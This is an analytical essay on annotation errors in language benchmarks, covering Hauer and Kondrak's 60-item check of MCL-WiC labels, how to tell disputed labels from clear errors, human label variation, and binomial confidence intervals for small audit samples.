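The fifth mismatch in the sample of 60 concerns *campaign*, which appears in "during the election campaign" in one sentence and "the campaign had a positive impact on behavior" in the other. The gold label is T, but the Oxford English Dictionary has separate definitions for an organised course of action to achieve a goal and for the actions of a political candidate in an election. MCL-WiC's rules require the same dictionary definition in both sentences for a T, so Hauer and Kondrak class the label as an annotation error.

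Other dictionaries also separate the senses in the three wrongly labelled items among ESCHER's 20 errors. Oxford and Merriam-Webster both distinguish *drive* as personal ambition from *drive* as an organised group effort. Merriam-Webster distinguishes *wedding* as a ceremony from *wedding* as any close joining of things. Wiktionary lists a financial or business *analyst* separately from someone who analyses. In all three items, as with *campaign*, the gold label is T but the checker's WordNet senses differ. The annotators apparently overlooked a distinction that a dictionary makes.

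Some of these distinctions are more convincing than others. Few people would confuse *drive* meaning ambition with a fund-raising *drive*, but many would say that a candidate and a health charity run campaigns in the same sense. The label for *campaign* is therefore disputed, and it counts as an error only because the benchmark's rules use dictionaries to settle the question.

Audits of WSD test sets contain clearer cases. In a sentence about companies that "cultivated close ties with the Iraqi Oil Ministry", the gold label gave *ties* the sense of a contest with no winner. Maru and colleagues' linguist changed it to the sense of a social or business relationship. The old label would be wrong whichever dictionary was used.

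One of the errors in lexEN is less absurd but just as easy to settle. In a sentence about verbal fireworks that have dominated some talks "for the past week", the old label for *week* was "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday". The new label is "any period of seven consecutive days". Nothing in the sentence suggests that the week started on a Sunday, and all three lexicographers independently chose the general sense.

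The other concerns *study* in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth". The old label was the activity of investigating, and the new one is the document that describes the findings. The sentence could be about either, but the next one refers to "the report", and after reading both, all three reviewers chose the document. An annotator who had seen only the first sentence might reasonably have chosen the activity, so a checker should use at least as much of the text as the original annotator had.

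Wrong labels are common in both word sense disambiguation and name-finding. Maru and colleagues' linguist found at least one wrong sense, with a better one available in WordNet, in 8.0% of the 5,523 items. This figure may well be too low, because the linguist could see the existing labels, and people tend to approve what they are shown. After the linguist's corrections, Philippov and colleagues still changed 211 of the labels. They looked only at suspicious items, so they do not give an error rate. In CoNLL-2003, Tag errors such as Antwerp make up 48% of the errors that Reiss and colleagues found.

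A plainly wrong label is the annotator's error, and the remedy is to relabel the item. In MCL-WiC, the checker should then also look at the paired item for the same word. Disputed labels are harder to settle. Philippov and colleagues decided in advance that a label would stand or change only if at least two of the three reviewers chose the same sense. This prevents one person's opinion from replacing another's. The reviewers were still not entirely independent of earlier judgements, because the review tool highlighted senses that previous annotators or models had favoured, without showing which source had favoured which sense.

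Sometimes more than one label is right. In "See Map 1 for the boundaries of the realms", the gold label for *boundaries* was "the limit of something in general". Maru and colleagues' linguist kept that sense and added a second, "a line that fixes the limits of an area". The standard scoring program gives full marks for either. The linguist added senses to 9.4% of the items, a larger share than had a wrong sense. This fix doesn't work for a word-in-context item, because accepting both T and F would make every answer correct.

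When reviewers cannot agree on an item, the only option left is to remove it. For *fundamental* in "some fundamental insights about the most basic workings of cancer", one lexicographer chose the sense about basic principles and another chose "far-reaching and thoroughgoing in effect". The third selected both, commenting, "Both senses fit perfectly". Philippov and colleagues dropped this item and 28 others on which the three reviewers reached no majority. They also dropped 27 items that reviewers could not answer, for a total of 56.

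### One, three or five errors in 60?

The number of errors that Hauer and Kondrak found in MCL-WiC depends on which faults count as errors:

| What is counted | Items | Share of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold labels only | 1 | 1.7% |
| Wrong labels and badly cut text | 3 | 5.0% |
| Wrong labels, badly cut text and senses missing from WordNet | 5 | 8.3% |

Only the count of one fits the definition of an annotation error, but that case is disputed, and the count leaves out any errors among the 55 matches. The count of three is more useful to someone who maintains the dataset, because *together* and *shiner* need attention whether or not their labels are right. The count of five measures how often WordNet and MCL-WiC don't match. The five should not all be counted against MCL-WiC, because editing that dataset could not fix *breach* or *spotter*. Scaled to the 8,000 training items, and ignoring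 sampling error, the three counts correspond to about 130, 400 and 670 items.

The same choice affects much larger audits. In Maru and colleagues' review, 8.0% of the items had a wrong sense. The total rises to 11.2% with segmentation errors and wrong parts of speech, to 18.0% with missing senses, and to 27.4% with items that only needed an additional sense. Missing senses do count against the benchmark here, because its gold labels are WordNet senses and a system can't choose a sense that WordNet lacks.

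Two error rates are therefore comparable only if they cover the same faults. A 2019 check of the CoNLL-2003 test items by Wang and colleagues found errors in 5.38% of the sentences. Reiss and colleagues compared this with their own results on the same items and attributed most of the difference to the earlier annotators not having looked for false word and sentence breaks. A checker can avoid this problem by reporting a separate count for each category, as Hauer and Kondrak do, so that readers can add up the ones that matter for their purpose.

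## How can a wrong label be told from a genuine exception?

Of the five mismatches in the 60-item check, *campaign* is the only one that Hauer and Kondrak could not trace to badly divided text or a gap in WordNet. The gold label is T, but the WordNet senses they chose for its two sentences differ. If the annotator made a mistake, the item has no bearing on the hypothesis. If the label is right, WordNet has split one meaning in two and the item is a genuine exception. It is also possible that competent readers disagree about whether the two meanings are the same, and then neither answer is plainly wrong.

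A checker who can choose freely among these readings can protect any hypothesis by calling every label that contradicts it a mistake. The choice therefore needs a reason independent of both WordNet and the checker's intuition about the word. Hauer and Kondrak based their reason on the benchmark's rules.

### The dictionary test

MCL-WiC's rules allow a T label only if both uses of the word share a dictionary definition. Hauer and Kondrak therefore count a T label as an error if a dictionary the annotators consulted defines the two uses separately. They applied this test to *campaign* and to the three labels they rejected in their earlier, non-random set of 20.

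The four cases are not equally strong:

| Word | The two definitions | Dictionary cited | Could one definition cover both uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *drive* | Ambition to achieve something; an organised effort by a number of people | Oxford and Merriam-Webster | No |
| *wedding* | A marriage ceremony; a joining in close association | Merriam-Webster | Probably not |
| *campaign* | An organised course of action to achieve a goal; a candidate's organised actions in an election | Oxford | Yes |
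| *analyst* | Someone who analyses; a financial or business analyst | Wiktionary | Yes |

One difference is whether the annotators used the dictionary in question. Martelli and colleagues name the Oxford Dictionary of English, but Hauer and Kondrak cite the Oxford English Dictionary, which is much larger. This may just be a mistake in the name, and the annotators may have used dictionaries that the organisers did not list. Still, the case against *analyst* relies only on Wiktionary, and there is no evidence that any annotator used it.

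The overlap between definitions is a bigger problem. An election campaign is an organised course of action to achieve a goal, so an annotator could have followed the rule by matching both sentences to that definition and answering T. Likewise, a financial analyst is someone who analyses. This reasoning does not work for *drive*, because ambition is not an organised effort. Hauer and Kondrak considered overlap when they looked for gaps in WordNet, but they do not report checking the dictionary definitions for it. On this evidence, *drive* and *wedding* are annotation errors, while *campaign* and *analyst* are disputed labels.

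The rule also leaves open what to do when dictionaries disagree. If Collins has one definition where Oxford has two, the same T label is right according to Collins and wrong according to Oxford. Hauer and Kondrak treat a single dictionary that separates the uses as enough to make the label wrong, but the rule's wording fits the opposite convention equally well.

The synonyms and paraphrases that annotators gave to justify their labels might have shown whether some of the disputed labels were errors or genuine exceptions. If an annotator had offered "organised effort" as a substitute for both uses of *campaign*, that would suggest they had considered the difference and judged it too small to count as a change in meaning. But the published files leave out these justifications and contain only the word, its part of speech, the sentences, the word's position and the label.

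### Can the hypothesis ever lose?

A strength of the test is that it avoids circularity. Hauer and Kondrak judged the label for *drive* against the dataset's stated rule and a dictionary that had no part in the hypothesis, and anyone can look the word up and repeat the step. If they had called the label wrong because WordNet has two senses, they would have assumed what they set out to show.

The difficulty is that a dictionary which separates the two uses rescues the hypothesis whichever way the mismatch runs. If the label is T, the dictionary shows that the annotator missed a distinction. If the label is F, it shows that WordNet lacks a sense. The possible verdicts are as follows:

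| Mismatch | A dictionary separates the uses | No dictionary separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Label T, different WordNet senses | Annotation error | Genuine exception |
| Label F, same WordNet sense | Gap in WordNet | Annotation error |

Under the MCL-WiC rule, an F label is wrong if the definitions are the same, so any case in the bottom right-hand corner would be a labelling error, though Hauer and Kondrak found none. The bottom left-hand corner could hold a genuine exception if WordNet had one broad sense that covered both uses. However, Hauer and Kondrak argue elsewhere in the paper that distinctions in other dictionaries either match existing WordNet concepts or "should lead to adding new concepts to WordNet". If so, no F label can count against the hypothesis.

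That leaves T labels for which WordNet has two senses and no dictionary separates the uses. These become rarer as a checker consults more dictionaries. If each of four dictionaries had an independent 30% chance of separating a given pair of uses, at least one would separate the pair 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$). Real dictionaries resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but each extra dictionary still adds a chance to explain an exception away.

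WordNet usually divides words more finely than dictionaries do. Philippov and colleagues compared it with five professional dictionaries, including Merriam-Webster and Collins, on 100 words with several meanings, and found an average of 4.44 senses per word in WordNet and 3.24 in the dictionaries. One would expect, then, a fair number of T labels where WordNet has two senses and the dictionaries only one. Hauer and Kondrak report none among the 60 items, and they call the close match remarkable given how fine WordNet's distinctions are. Their result is probably the check's best evidence for the hypothesis, even though the sense choices may not have been independent.

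Another weakness is that Hauer and Kondrak consulted dictionaries only when a label seemed to contradict their hypothesis. Half of MCL-WiC's labels are T, so a sample of 60 should contain about 30 of them, nearly all in agreement with WordNet. If ten of those also failed the dictionary test, the failure rate for T labels would be about a third, and the result for *campaign* would mean little. If none failed, that result would be convincing evidence.

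Their general defence is that only a substantial fraction of exceptions would refute the hypothesis. This is a reasonable standard for a claim about language, where almost every rule has exceptions. But only unexplained exceptions count towards the fraction, so if a checker can explain nearly every exception, the fraction will stay close to zero whatever the threshold.

In a later paper, *Taxonomy of Problems in Lexical Semantics*, Hauer and Kondrak (2023) extended the hypothesis to words in different languages and ran three more experiments with programs. They examined 50 wrong answers from each experiment by hand. They blamed most of the 150 on the programs and the rest on badly divided text, missing senses and two probable annotation errors, so again they found no counter-example. In one of the probable annotation errors, the gold data gave *campo*, Spanish for a piece of open land, as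 a translation of *field* in "effective law enforcement in the field". They now say explicitly that a small number of exceptions would not invalidate the theory, and that finding few exceptions supports it but does not prove it.

The overall scores in these experiments matter as much as the 150 items. For each experiment, the researchers forecast how accurate the programs should be if the hypothesis were true. In the original paper, they forecast 34% for an experiment that used a word-in-context system to choose WordNet senses. The result was 47.9%, which Hauer and Kondrak counted as evidence for the hypothesis. In the later paper, they forecast about 75% for an experiment on word pairs in two languages, and the results ranged from 51.8% to 55.1%. Hauer and Kondrak point out that the forecast did not allow for badly divided text or missing senses. They may well be right, since the program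 had chosen a wrong sense in 41 of the 50 errors they examined. Even so, the experiments hardly tested the hypothesis if a score above the forecast counted as support and a score 20 points below it was blamed on the resources.

### Safeguards for the adjudication

A checker can avoid most of these problems by writing the rule down before seeing any mismatches. The rule should specify which dictionaries to use, how many of them must separate the two uses, and what to do when one definition covers both. For MCL-WiC, the rule might be that a T label is wrong if at least two of Merriam-Webster, the Oxford Dictionary of English and Collins separate the uses and neither definition covers both.

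The same rule should then apply to the conforming items labelled T. In a sample of 60, that means looking up about 30 words.

The person who applies the rule should not know what the hypothesis predicts. For example, a lexicographer could match each of the two sentences to a dictionary definition without seeing the WordNet senses or the gold label.

The checker should report unresolved cases separately instead of forcing them into a category, as Hauer and Kondrak did with *richly*. In their review of 363 suspicious WSD items, Philippov and colleagues published every lexicographer's choice and reasons, even for the items they dropped, so that others can apply a different rule to the same judgements.

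These safeguards could change the verdict on *campaign*. If the broader dictionary definition covers both uses, the T label is correct, and the item is a genuine exception because its two uses have different WordNet senses. One exception in 60 is not a substantial fraction, so the hypothesis would still hold. But reporting one accepted exception would be more informative than reporting "no clear exceptions", because the method allows so many ways to explain exceptions away.

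### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

A dictionary can settle a label only if the benchmark's rules refer to one. Most language benchmarks have no such authority, so researchers have looked for evidence in the annotators' reasoning. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference. In this task, the annotator assumes that a premise is true and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

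Four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, labelled 500 items drawn at random from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. They gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. They saw the explanations without names and made 7,732 judgements in all.

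Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. If at least one does, they treat the label as correct, even if it conflicts with another label for the same item. An item can therefore have two or three correct labels.

In one item, the premise is that "they made little effort" to convert local people despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, with an unrelated explanation about a speaker who "does not understand". All four, including the person who wrote that explanation, rejected it in the second round, so the entailment label is clearly an error.

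Another item shows the limits of the definition. The premise is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the pair a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so most of the annotator's peers found acceptable a label that the annotator had come to consider an error.

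The first round produced 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors. Removing these reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so the annotations still varied considerably. Agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels with explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. Part of that increase comes from the filter itself, because it removes labels that other annotators disagree with.

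They also tested how well programs could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and the researchers counted the errors in the top 100, where chance would give about 15:

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Best method based on how a small model learns each label | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
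| GPT-4 | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

GPT-4 did nearly as well here as the other annotators' judgements, but much worse over the full ranking. It saw the explanations, which gave it an advantage over the methods based on a small model, which did not. It is also a 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. *EVADE* (2025) extends the approach by having language models write the explanations as well as judge them. For a small hand check, the most useful result is that votes from four trained people identified errors better than those from 100 crowd workers.

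The same procedure would work for *campaign*. The organisers of MCL-WiC could show the original annotator both Oxford definitions and ask whether they would keep the T label. If the annotator withdrew it, that would suggest an oversight. If the annotator replied that an election campaign is just one kind of organised action, the label would be a considered judgement, and Hauer and Kondrak would have to treat it as a dispute or an exception.

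### Wrong labels and hard items

Withdrawing a label does not always mean it was wrong. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman described a study in which people marked metaphors in a text, returned to their work four to eight weeks later, and withdrew some of their own marks. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman take this as a sign that the items were hard and that people had resolved their doubts differently each time. By the definition in *VARIERR NLI*, some of those withdrawn marks would be errors. A third round of judgements might help to separate slips from doubts, because someone who has noticed a slip should keep rejecting the label, while someone in doubt may change their mind again.

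Beigman Klebanov and Beigman built a simple model of this uncertainty in which every item is either easy or hard. Annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones as if by tossing a coin. Two annotators therefore agree on a hard item half the time, which makes some hard items look easy.

Suppose two people label 1,000 items with two equally common labels and disagree on 100. If they disagree only on hard items, where both guess at random, their guesses should also have matched on about 100 other hard items. About 11% of the 900 agreed labels would then match only by chance, even though kappa is 0.8, which most researchers consider good. Allowing for random variation, the share under this model is at most 13.8% with 95% confidence. A third annotator would cut this limit to 7.7%, because three random guesses match only a quarter of the time.

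A dataset with low overall agreement can also contain many good labels. If five people label 1,000 items and all agree on 660, kappa may be only about 0.64. But five people choosing between two labels by coin toss would all agree on only about one item in 16, so with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of those 660 labels are due to luck.

Under these assumptions, kappa is roughly the share of easy items. MCL-WiC's kappa of 0.968 would mean that about 3% of its English items are hard, or about two in a sample of 60, so one disputed label like *campaign* is not surprising. The model is crude because it leaves out mistakes on easy items and can't detect a misreading that both annotators share.

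Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend leaving hard items out of test data, because nobody can say which answer a system should give. But they want researchers to keep studying these items, since hard cases are where a theory is most likely to have problems. Hauer and Kondrak use a benchmark to test a theory, so this distinction matters for their check. Researchers can reasonably drop *campaign* and *richly* when ranking systems, but they should look at these words first when testing whether WordNet senses match meanings.

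### Disagreement as information

Many researchers now think that disagreement between annotators contains useful information, which is a reason to record who chose what. Barbara Plank's 2022 term for it is *human label variation*, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues define as different labels that annotators assign to the same item for valid reasons. They cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had 50 crowd workers label each of nearly 500 inference items and concluded that the disagreements could not be dismissed as noise. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four annotators of *VARIERR NLI* used the three labels in different proportions and were "not interchangeable". This is compatible with the coin-toss model, which allows each annotator a differently weighted coin, but it means that the label depends on who was asked.

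Benchmark makers have to decide how to score items whose labels are disputed. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes careless labels, items with no clear answer because the guidelines are vague, and items that people legitimately interpret in different ways. Its example of a legitimate dispute is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some officials have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl report that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found about 20% of items in several inference datasets to be significantly ambiguous.

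They think that careless labels can largely be prevented by having several annotators label each item, and vague guidelines by planning and pilot work. The problem with *campaign* could be vague guidelines. If MCL-WiC's guidelines had said which dictionary takes priority and what to do when one definition includes another, there might have been no dispute.

Bowman and Dahl offer two ways to handle legitimate disagreements. The simpler is to find the ambiguous items and discard them. This need not remove a whole topic from the test, because a multiple-choice question can pair a debatable answer with others that are plainly wrong, and a good system should then choose the debatable one. The other is to keep the ambiguous items without giving them a single label. A system could predict what share of people would choose each answer, or receive credit for any answer that reliable annotators support.

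For a word-in-context item, only predicting the share of annotators who chose each label would work. If 14 of 20 annotators judged that *campaign* has the same meaning in both sentences, a system would score well by predicting about 70% for T. This requires 20 judgements per item, where the benchmark now has one or two. Leaving ambiguous items in with a single label takes less work, but Bowman and Dahl warn that a system can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually give, and then beat any individual person who simply reports an honest reading. Its score would look like evidence of superhuman understanding but would partly reflect skill at guessing the majority view.

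### Senses that experts cannot tell apart

All of this assumes that the WordNet side of the comparison is reliable. Hauer and Kondrak argue that WordNet's links between words help people to assign every use of a word objectively to a single concept. They also note that annotators gave just one sense to 99.7% of the labelled words in SemCor, a large collection of text with WordNet senses. But that figure doesn't show that different annotators would have chosen the same sense.

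In the review by Philippov and colleagues, all three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items. Pairwise agreement ranged from 46.8% to 59.0%, and kappa for all three was 0.537. Models had disputed these items, so agreement on ordinary ones is presumably much higher. The lexicographers worked from definitions and examples. Hauer and Kondrak also used WordNet's synonyms and more general terms, which may settle some cases.

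Many of the disagreements were over very small differences in meaning. In a news report that there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion", two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of *evidence*, a basis for belief. The third chose the legal sense because the report was about a court ruling. In another item, a quotation ended with "says Ray White", and the lexicographers disagreed over whether *says* meant speaking aloud or stating an opinion. One of them remarked that the words might have come from a written statement, and even a careful reader could not tell from the text whether they had.

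Philippov and colleagues then merged closely related senses into broader groups and rescored the same choices. Full agreement rose from 35.5% to 63.1%, and kappa rose from 0.537 to 0.740. Merging the senses produced unanimity on 42.7% of the items where the lexicographers had disagreed.

Merging any senses would raise agreement, since annotators would have fewer options to choose from. To measure this effect, the researchers made 1,000 random groupings, which shuffled each word's senses but kept the same number and sizes of groups as the real grouping. The real grouping raised kappa by 0.203, more than any of the random ones, which raised it by 0.093 on average. So a little under half of the improvement can be expected from any merging of that extent, and the rest comes from merging the particular senses that experts confuse.

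Because the researchers' own company had developed the grouping for a learner's dictionary, they repeated the analysis with three public groupings. Kappa rose with all three, to 0.683, 0.645 and 0.575, so the rise does not depend on using the company's grouping, though its size varies with the grouping used.

Language models show the same pattern. On the 307 items that kept a label after the review, agreement between lexicographers (measured by kappa) averaged 0.600 with fine senses, and agreement between a lexicographer and one of three leading models averaged 0.549. With broader senses, the figures were 0.805 and 0.812, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models agreed with one another far more than with any person, with a kappa of 0.932 on the broader senses. Philippov and colleagues attribute this to shared biases as well as shared competence. In one sentence about a "negotiation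 text", all three models chose the same sense of *negotiation* and all three lexicographers chose another. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a disputed gold label is wrong.

If word senses are unstable, the prediction in a check like Hauer and Kondrak's can depend on the checker. Suppose an item pairs the sentence about the jury with another that plainly uses *evidence* in the everyday sense. A checker who reads the first as everyday evidence derives T, and one who reads it as legal evidence derives F. Whatever the gold label is, one of them will record a match and the other a mismatch.

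Broader senses would remove some of these accidental mismatches, and might well remove the one for *campaign*. They would also create new mismatches wherever an MCL-WiC annotator correctly answered F because of a distinction that the broader list no longer makes. A checker can compare the labels against both the fine and the broad senses with little extra work, because the broader answers follow automatically from the fine ones. Mismatches that appear at only one level probably reflect how finely the list divides the word. Those that appear at both levels are most worth checking in a dictionary or with the annotator.

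## How much can a sample of 60 items establish?

Hauer and Kondrak report a 91.7% success rate on a sample of 60 items. The other 7,940 items in the English training set of MCL-WiC may fit their hypothesis more or less often, and a second random sample of 60 would probably have given a different count. A *confidence interval* shows how far the rate in a sample could plausibly be from the rate in the whole dataset by chance.

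It is easiest to start from the other end. Suppose that exactly 90% of the 8,000 items conform to the hypothesis, so each random draw has a 0.9 chance of producing a conforming item. When each of $n$ draws has the same chance $p$ of success and no draw affects another, the number of successes follows the *binomial distribution*:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of getting $k$ successes and $n-k$ failures in one particular order, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible orders. With $n = 60$ and $p = 0.9$, the chance of exactly 55 successes is about 17%, and about 95% of samples contain between 50 and 58 successes. So a sample from a dataset with a true rate of 90% can easily have a rate of 83% or 97%.

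A checker, by contrast, knows the count but not $p$. The checker can try candidate values of $p$ and discard those that make the observed count too unlikely. If only 70% of the dataset conformed, about one sample in 20,000 would have 55 or more successes, so 70% is not plausible. If 90% conformed, a count of 55 would be ordinary, so 90% remains plausible. The confidence interval contains the values that remain.

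The "95%" describes how often the method's intervals contain the true rate over many samples. If a thousand teams each drew their own 60 items and calculated an interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true rate. The figure does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, although people commonly read it that way (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). That kind of statement requires a *credible interval*, which depends on an assumption about how likely each rate was before the check. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, then after 55 successes in 60 there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between 81.9% and 96.3%.

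### Three intervals for 55 out of 60

The textbook formula gives the *Wald interval*. In large samples, the sample rates form a bell curve around the true rate $p$. Their typical distance from it, the *standard error*, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors. Since the checker does not know $p$, the formula uses the observed rate, $\hat{p}$, in its place:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

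For 55 out of 60, the standard error is 0.036 and the margin is 0.070, so the interval runs from 84.7% to 98.7%.

Replacing $p$ with $\hat{p}$ makes the interval unreliable when the true rate is near 0 or 1. If a sample happens to contain very few failures, the estimated success rate is too high and the margin too small. With 60 successes in 60 the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the whole dataset is certain to conform. With 59 in 60 the interval runs from 95.1% to an impossible 101.6%.

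The *Wilson interval* avoids the substitution. It tests each candidate $p$ with that candidate's own standard error and keeps it if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The two limits are the solutions of $(\hat{p}-p)^2 = z^2 p(1-p)/n$, where $z = 1.96$. This is a quadratic equation in $p$, and solving it gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

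For 55 out of 60, the limits are 81.9% and 96.4%. Their midpoint is 89.2%, a little below the observed 91.7%, because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%. *Confidence intervals*, in the statistical handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a lower limit that can never be negative as an advantage of the formula.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, or exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit, 81.6%, is the value of $p$ at which 55 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit, 97.2%, is the value at which 55 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

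One can test all three methods by choosing a true rate, finding which counts lead to an interval that contains it, and adding up the probabilities of those counts. The last column does this for samples of 60 from a dataset with a true success rate of 95%:

| Method | Interval for 55 out of 60 | Share of intervals that contain a true rate of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 84.7% to 98.7% | 81% |
| Wilson | 81.9% to 96.4% | 97% |
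| Clopper-Pearson | 81.6% to 97.2% | 99% |

The Wald interval does so badly here because it misses the true rate whenever a sample contains 59 or 60 successes, which happens 19% of the time.

A larger sample does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often a 95% Wald interval contains a true defect rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. One defect in 591 gives an upper limit just above 0.5%, while one defect in 592 gives an upper limit just below it. About 15% of samples have exactly one defect, and at 592 their intervals no longer contain the true rate. The paper also shows that good results are not guaranteed by the rule, often given in textbooks, of using the Wald interval only when you expect at least five or ten successes and as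 many failures.

Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after simulating 80,000 evaluations of language models, each with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over all possible accuracies. They recommend Wilson or credible intervals instead. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using the bootstrap on small samples. This popular method builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the data.

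The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson is less clear. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than it needs to be. Klie and colleagues, in their paper on efficient quality estimation, prefer it for annotation errors because its coverage never falls below 95%. For 55 out of 60, the limits differ by less than a percentage point, so either will do. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues also recommend a shortcut that doesn't require software, which is to add two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula. That turns 55 out of 60 into 57 out of 64 and gives an interval of 81.4% to 96.7%.

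By any of these methods, the check is consistent with one item in 28 failing to conform and with almost one in five doing so.

### One error, three errors or none

The five mismatches include one probable annotation error and two cases of badly divided text, so the number of faults in the sample is one, three or five, depending on what counts. The exact intervals are as follows:

| Faults in 60 | Rate in the sample | Exact 95% interval | Items out of 8,000 |
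|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.04% to 8.9% | 3 to 720 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.0% to 13.9% | 80 to 1,110 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 2.8% to 18.4% | 220 to 1,470 |

These intervals extend much further above the observed rate than below it, because an error rate cannot fall below zero. If only *campaign* is wrong, the observed rate is one in 60, and the training set could contain anywhere from almost no annotation errors to about 700. The sample does not clearly show that the dataset has a lower error rate than CoNLL-2003, for which Klie and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.1% wrong labels in the test set.

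Hauer and Kondrak themselves count none of the five as a genuine exception to their hypothesis. Their result is then 0 exceptions in 60, for which the Wald interval is useless, since it runs from zero to zero. But the binomial distribution gives a simple answer. If a share $p$ of the dataset consists of exceptions, the chance of drawing none in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that a clean sample leaves plausible is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

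$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that they have treated more than 30 patients. With 60 items it gives 3/60, or 5%, and the exact solution is 4.9%. (This puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit, because the lower limit can only be zero. The two-sided method used in the table would give 6.0%.)

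Even if all five explanations are right, the training set could contain about 400 genuine exceptions. Hauer and Kondrak say that a "substantial fraction" of exceptions would refute the hypothesis, so whether 400 matters depends on what fraction they mean. If they mean 10%, the check is informative, because a dataset with that many exceptions would produce a clean sample of 60 only 0.2% of the time. It is much less informative if they mean 2%, since a clean sample would then turn up 30% of the time. If *campaign* is a genuine exception, the one-sided upper limit on the exception rate rises from about 5% to 7.7%.

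### How many items would be enough?

The sample size is under a square root in the standard error, so halving the margin takes four times as many items. This table shows the exact interval when 5% of the checked labels are wrong:

| Items checked | Labels found wrong | Exact 95% interval | Half the interval's width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 1.0% to 13.9% | 6.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 4.8 |
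| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% | 3.3 |
| 500 | 25 | 3.3% to 7.3% | 2.0 |

Adding 40 items to a sample of 60 reduces the margin of error by 1.6 points, while adding 300 items to a sample of 200 reduces it by only 1.3 points.

To choose a size in advance, a checker decides on an acceptable margin $h$, guesses the error rate, and rearranges the Wald formula:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

With a guess of 5% and a margin of two points, the formula gives $n = 3.84 \times 0.0475 / 0.0004$, or about 456 items. This is slightly too low, since the last row of the table shows that an exact interval needs about 500 items for the same margin. The guess affects the sample size more than the choice of interval does. If the true rate is 10%, the same margin takes about 864 items. A first sample of 60 is a sensible way to improve the guess before committing to a larger sample.

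A fixed margin can also be unsuitable. Two points either way is reasonable for an error rate of 5% but too wide to be much use for a rate of 1%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, therefore argue for setting the margin relative to the rate. A margin of two points on 5% is 40% of the rate. The same relative margin on 1% is 0.4 points, and the formula then gives about 2,380 items, so datasets with very few label errors need large samples for a precise estimate.

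The rule of three can also give the sample size needed to show that the error rate is below some limit, which is about 3 divided by that limit. Supporting the claim that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong therefore takes about 300 items with no errors. A single error in those 300 would leave the claim unsupported, so it is safer to plan for a larger sample.

Few dataset makers do any of these calculations. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of those that used human annotation reported an error rate. The average rate was 8.3% and the median was 6.0%. Of the 80 rates they found, 64 came from inspecting a subset of the data, with a median size of 200 items. Finding 12 errors in 200 items, which matches both medians, gives an exact interval from about 3% to 10%.

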